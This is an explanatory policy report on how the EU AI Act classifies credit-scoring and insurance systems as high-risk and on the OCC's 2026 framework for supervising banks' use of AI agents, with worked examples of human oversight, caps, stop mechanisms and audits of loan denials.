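The high-risk rules cover credit scoring of sole traders, who count as natural persons under the Act, but not of limited companies. If a company's owner backs its loan, the Commission would also exclude the check on her own creditworthiness, because the company is the main beneficiary. This reading is hard to justify on grounds of harm, since she could lose her savings if the company defaults.

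### The exception for fraud detection

Point 5(b) exempts AI that detects financial fraud, such as a program that looks for altered payslips. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. The European Commission would then keep the system outside the high-risk class even when its output is used in the credit assessment.

Exempting fraud detection from the high-risk rules makes sense for catching forgers, since a full explanation of how they were caught could help them avoid detection next time. But if a fraud program mistakes an honest applicant's unusual payslip for a forgery, she may lose the loan without the protections she would have had if a credit model had rated her risk too high.

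Point 5(c) has no such exception. A system that prices life insurance remains high-risk if the insurer adds a feature that looks for false answers about smoking. Only a fraud system that is truly separate falls outside the high-risk rules. The lack of an exception matters mainly when people apply for a policy, because software that screens their later claims is generally outside those rules anyway.

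### Why adding a reviewer changes nothing

A system stays in the high-risk class even if an employee has real influence over decisions, although that influence can take a bank outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement doesn't change.

A credit-scoring system remains high-risk when a bank officer confirms each score, whether or not she can change the outcome. If she can't, the software still evaluates creditworthiness and she adds nothing. The power to overturn a score doesn't change the classification either. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow overrides, so exempting systems that allow them would defeat the requirement's purpose.

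Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects deviations from past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment. A program that only turns payslips into data fields could qualify. How people use a system can help show that its task is this limited.

A language model that drafts a loan memo probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption if the memo recommends refusal. The European Commission considers that a system plays a decisive role if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, so its task is not preparatory. The payslip program would also lose its exemption if it were part of a larger system that scores applicants, as would agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

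Credit scoring systems can hardly ever qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), because it excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their economic situation, as credit scoring does.

### The delay to December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start date for the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, although both began as parts of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the final law sets a fixed date, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

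The main reasons legislators gave for the delay were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what effective oversight means and risk a penalty if the regulator disagrees. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the standard on human oversight was still in development.

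The case against the delay is that these failures leave applicants without the new protections for 16 more months, while lenders keep using the systems. Some of the postponed duties also depend little on technical standards. A bank doesn't need a standard to appoint an officer who may overrule the score, or to work out whom wrong refusals would hurt. The bank does rely partly on the provider's instructions, so legislators couldn't have completely separated its duties from the provider's. But they could have first required banks to appoint competent overseers and prepare an initial version of the impact assessment.

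The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A system that is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring product in November 2027 can sell the same design to other banks in 2030 without meeting those rules. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline.

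This rewards lenders for leaving old models alone, even when the economy changes. It is also unclear how much a lender can retrain a model before its design has changed significantly. The European Commission considers the banking rules on material model changes relevant for scores that banks also use to calculate how much capital they need.

The start date of the right to an explanation is uncertain. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The right is in Article 86, which is in a later chapter, and the general date of 2 August 2026 still seems to apply there, judging by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no credit score is legally high-risk until December 2027. A lender could also argue that the exemption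 for older systems covers Article 86, because its wording exempts their operators from the whole regulation.

### Should health claims be outside?

Under the Commission's reading, a lender's credit-scoring system is high-risk but a health insurer's claims-handling system is not, even though a wrongly refused claim can cost a person far more. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses a woman a one-year loan of €1,000, and she borrows elsewhere at a rate 15 percentage points higher, which costs her about €150. If her private health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an €8,000 operation, she has to find €8,000 or go without treatment.

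Claims handling falls outside the high-risk rules because of the wording of point 5(c), which covers "risk assessment and pricing". An insurer does this when it decides whether to offer a policy and on what terms. Claims software checks whether a claim is valid under an existing policy, or calculates the payment. The European Commission considers these claims tasks distinct from risk assessment and pricing, "even though their outcome might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". It regards the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so a use can't become high-risk merely because it is harmful.

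The Commission's reading is the more natural one, because "pricing" and "risk assessment" are ordinary insurance terms for what happens before a policy is issued or changed. But the heading of point 5 refers to the "enjoyment" of essential services as well as access to them, and the Commission's definition of risk assessment includes deciding whether to "deliver" insurance services. A claimant could argue that an insurer which refuses a valid claim has failed to deliver the service.

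Practical arguments also support the boundary. A claimant can enforce her contract, whereas nobody is entitled to a loan, and a low credit score can count against an applicant at several lenders. High-risk duties could also slow payment of the many routine claims. These arguments support leaving small, automatic payments outside the high-risk rules. They are much weaker for denials of expensive treatment, because a right to sue doesn't help a patient who needs an operation this month.

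The Act treats public benefits more strictly than private insurance claims, even when the potential harm is the same. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, including health care. The European Commission would classify software that flags sickness benefit claims for investigation as high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A flag from a private insurer's software can have the same effects. A local authority's system for allocating home-care hours would also be high-risk, but a private insurer could use a program like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for nursing care without falling under the high-risk rules.

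Other EU rules still protect private claimants. These include Article 22 of the GDPR, which sets stricter conditions for health data, and EIOPA's opinion on insurers' use of AI. The Insurance Distribution Directive also requires member states to provide a way to complain about insurers and to ensure that complaints receive a reply.

Parts of the AI Act also apply to claims handling. For instance, an insurer must help its staff learn about AI, but since the July amendments it doesn't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of knowledge. Under Article 26, a lender must go further and assign oversight of a credit score to someone competent to do it.

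The Commission could close this gap without a new law. Article 7 lets it add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the listed areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Private health insurance is in the same area as credit scoring, so the Commission would mainly have to show that the risk is at least as great. It could limit the addition to software that denies medical treatment or recommends denying it, and exclude the automatic payment of a €60 pharmacy bill.

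## The OCC framework: supervising AI agents in banks

The EU's AI Act sets out a bank's duties in legislation. US banking agencies rely more on examiners, officials who inspect a bank's records and controls and tell its managers what needs fixing. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk that examiners used, but the new guidance does not cover language models or AI agents. On 4 November, one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework deals mainly with language models and AI agents.

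### The April revision

A model can harm a bank if its estimates are wrong or if staff use it for a purpose it doesn't suit. Model risk management aims to prevent both. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models. Validators check whether a model's design makes sense and whether its estimates match what happened later. For example, if a bank made 5,000 loans, each with a predicted default risk of 6%, it should expect about 300 defaults. Chance would usually move that number by about 17, so if 390 borrowers default, the model is probably understating risk.

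The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A credit score fits this definition. The agencies exclude software that only follows fixed rules, such as a rule engine. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

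There was a reasonable case for leaving agents out, because methods designed for scores suit them badly. The same file always produces the same score, and the bank can later compare that score with the borrower's repayments. An agent may act differently on identical files, and its behavior may change overnight when a supplier updates the language model it runs on. A validator would need other tests, such as running the agent 20 times on one application. If the agent recommended refusal 14 times and approval 6 times, the applicant's result would depend on which run the bank happened to use.

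But for more than six months, these agencies had no guidance written for banks that deployed agents. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asked whether a bank could immediately name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. In May, the law firm Goodwin took an OCC report on risks to banks as a sign that guidance was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that examiners already had tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

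### What the OCC means by "super intelligence"

The title of the OCC's November framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading. The OCC took the term from a presidential executive order published on 2 October, and uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This definition includes even an ordinary model that predicts loan defaults, whereas elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any human.

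The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, but the OCC considers the November framework more applicable to generative and agentic models. Many lending systems combine both kinds. For example, a language model might read an applicant's payslip, a conventional model might score her, and an agent might send the refusal. If the language model misreads her income, the score will be wrong even if the scoring model works correctly. Validators who test only the scoring model will miss the error, so someone has to test the whole sequence.

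### How much oversight an agent needs

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the framework by the law firm Morrison Foerster, uses the usual distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each output or action, and a human on the loop, who must have the "authority and practical ability to intervene" in a running system. Practical ability is the harder condition to meet. For example, an employee with the authority to press a stop button lacks the practical ability to intervene if they first hear of a fault a week later.

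A bank can decide how closely people should be involved in an AI agent's work by considering the consequences of a mistake, how easily the bank can reverse it, how independently the agent acts and how many cases it handles. An agent that handles thousands of cases a day can do more damage, but people have less time to check each case.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that as the potential consequences increase, a bank could give the agent less autonomy and require more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less than these consequences, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

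This is a sensible way to rank agents, but the OCC also lets a bank consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a use. A bank could put an agent that denies loans in a lower tier because an employee approves each denial, but an employee who approves everything doesn't reduce the risk. The European Commission avoids this problem by classifying a credit-scoring system by its purpose, whether or not anyone reviews the scores. A US examiner could avoid it by first assessing how risky the agent would be with no reviewer, and accepting a lower tier only if the bank can show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

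### No bank has to follow it

The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards for banks. The OCC wrote it as a resource for examiners and doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's summary mostly lists things a bank "may" do. Banks will probably still read the framework because it shows them what examiners might ask.

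Examiners also have less freedom to criticise banks than they used to. In August 2026, regulators introduced standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. These standards could make it hard to fault a bank for reviewing denials poorly. A bank that wrongly refuses good applicants loses some profit but is in no danger of failing. The evidence that its reviewers sign denials without reading them is mostly in its logs, and an examiner who found it might still be unable to call the problem a material financial risk.

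The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap these limits, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

### Three lending agents

The table below applies the four factors to three imaginary agents and suggests controls for each. It is an illustration and not the OCC's own classification.

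| | Drafts loan memos | Raises credit limits | Denies applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A banker may rely on a wrong summary | A customer may borrow more than she can repay | An applicant loses the loan |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct until the banker decides | The bank can cut an unused limit but can't undo spending | The bank can reopen the case, but perhaps too late |
| Autonomy | Drafts only | Changes accounts | Decides and sends the notice |
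| Volume | Dozens a day | Thousands overnight | Hundreds a day |
| Review | The banker checks the memo against the documents | A person approves large increases and samples the rest | A person decides every case that requires judgment |
| Limits | Can read files but not change them | Caps on each increase and on the daily total | Can deny alone only under fixed rules, such as a minimum age |
| Logs | Sources, draft and the banker's changes | Old and new limits, data used, version of the agent | Data used, reasons, reviewer, documents opened |
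| Stop mechanism | Bankers write their own memos | All limits stay where they are | Denials wait for staff |

The memo agent appears the safest, since it can't act on anything. But if it leaves out the borrower's explanation for an old lawsuit, the banker may refuse a good loan without knowing one exists. Linking each figure to a page in the file would help the banker catch wrong numbers, but not omissions. To catch omissions, the bank could have a second banker read some of the original files without the memo and compare conclusions.

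For the agent that raises credit limits, caps matter more than review. Suppose it can raise no more than 500 limits a day, by no more than $1,000 each. A fault can then add at most $500,000 of new credit a day, or $1.5 million if the bank takes three days to notice. Without the daily cap, the agent could raise 200,000 limits overnight, adding up to $200 million. The caps have to be in separate software that the agent can't change. They protect the bank better than they protect each customer, because someone whose income the agent misread can still run up $1,000 of debt she can't afford.

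The agent that denies applications is the hardest to stop safely. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications each working day, and its staff can decide 200 a day without the agent. If a fault takes ten working days to fix, 8,000 people will be waiting. Staff alone would need another 40 working days to clear that backlog, even if no new applications arrived, but Regulation B gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant. The lender therefore needs a fallback that it has tested in advance, such as an older scorecard that can approve the clearest cases. Morrison Foerster notes that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend the system and keep working.

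A bank that considered only its own money would rank these agents differently. The credit limit agent could cost it millions, while the agent that denies applications would mostly lose it customers who never contact it again. The OCC's factors include the effect on customers as well as the financial impact, but the bank decides how much weight to give each.

### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. It argued that the OCC had failed to address the risk that AI models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial can claim "its processes are credible". He gave the OCC some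 credit for addressing AI at all. The previous week, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

The OCC holds that AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. A bank that denies an application must already give accurate reasons, whatever software it used, as FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) also points out. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC lists explainability among the risk factors in its framework and acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain.

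So the law already provides much of what LeFlore wants, but an applicant can't check whether the reasons she receives are the true ones. The case for independent audits is therefore stronger than the case for explanations. An auditor could take a sample of denials, change the factors named in each notice and rerun the model to see whether the applicant would have qualified. FinRegLab, which studies financial technology, describes lenders testing whether an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. An examiner with access to the bank's systems could ask for the results of those tests.

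The group's other main complaint was about responsibility. Phillip Basil, who directs its work on financial stability, said the framework omits the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework does say that the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives, assign responsibilities and receive information about important uses of AI. But listing what directors may do is weaker than stating that they are responsible for the result. If an agent wrongly denied loans to 1,000 people, the board could answer that it had appointed someone to oversee the agent.

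Basil also found the OCC inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, and this criticism has some merit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it, meaning how much of that risk they will accept. Yet it suggests that the board may set one. The two statements are compatible, because a bank can set a separate risk appetite without being required to. The choice matters in practice because a bank's limits and controls follow from its risk appetite.

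A faulty agent might cause slightly more bad loans, slightly more complaints and a few wrong notices. If separate teams track credit, operational and compliance risk, each may see a small problem, and nobody may notice that all three have the same cause. A separate risk category for AI would make the link easier to see, but credit officers might then leave the agent's mistakes to an AI team that knows little about lending. A bank would solve most of this without a new category if it kept a list of its agents and gave each one a named owner who receives all three kinds of report.

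### Answering for the process or deciding each case

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warned that human review of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

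The officials' argument is a good one for memos. A banker who approves memos one at a time didn't choose the supplier, the documents the agent reads or the instruction to keep each memo to a page. Those choices affect every memo, and if the bank's only control is the banker's signature, nobody is responsible for them. The experiments with loan officers also support the officials' argument, since reviewers who had no information beyond what the software used did not improve its results.

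Making someone accountable for the process can also prevent mistakes that reviewers would have to catch one by one. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and normally denies 2,000. An update makes its agent mistake weekly pay for monthly pay in 1% of applications. The agent denies all 100, 80 of which it would otherwise have approved, so denials rise to 2,080. Chance typically moves the monthly figure by about 40, so someone watching the denial rate might not notice for months. A reviewer who checked the payslip could spot the first case, but someone responsible for the process could have prevented all 100 by testing the update on old applications first.

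If 1% of applications trigger the fault, there is a 37% chance that 100 random test files include none of them, and a 5% chance that 300 include none. Deliberately including a few people who are paid weekly would take less work and be more reliable.

Such tests are much less helpful to an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt. The agent handles her file as its designers intended, so the bank will probably discover the mistake only if someone asks her about it. This is the main reason to have a person decide each denial.

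The person who answers for the process also needs to know how many denials are wrong. The lender can't learn this from repayment records, but one way to estimate it is to review a random sample of denials. Suppose underwriters call 200 of the 2,000 people denied in a month, at $40 per review, and conclude that the lender should have approved 10 of them. That is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 9%, so between about 55 and 180 of the month's denials were probably wrong.

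For $8,000, the lender has learned how well its process works and can offer loans to those 10 people. If the 5% estimate is right, about 90 others were wrongly denied and won't be told. Reviewing the remaining 1,800 denials would cost another $72,000, or $800 for each mistake corrected if the underwriters catch every one. That is hard to justify if a wrongly refused applicant can borrow elsewhere for an extra $300, but easy if the loan would have kept her business open.

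The officials' emphasis also reflects their jobs. The Financial Stability Board is concerned with threats to the financial system, and a fault that affects thousands of loans is a greater threat than one wrong refusal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has more reason to consider the individual borrower, because it supervises how firms treat their customers. It published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026, after members of Parliament criticised the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

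Making an executive responsible for the process can fail in the same way as making an employee sign each denial, because neither proves that the person is exercising oversight. Many British financial firms have AI policies but no ongoing monitoring, so an executive at one of them would be responsible for a process they couldn't observe.

The executive answers to the board and the supervisor, and the OCC framework also doesn't give the applicant a right to speak to anyone who could change the decision. A bank can still make the executive responsible for applicants' access to such a person by requiring the executive to report how many denied applicants reached one, how many of those denials were reversed by that person, and what the bank changed as a result.
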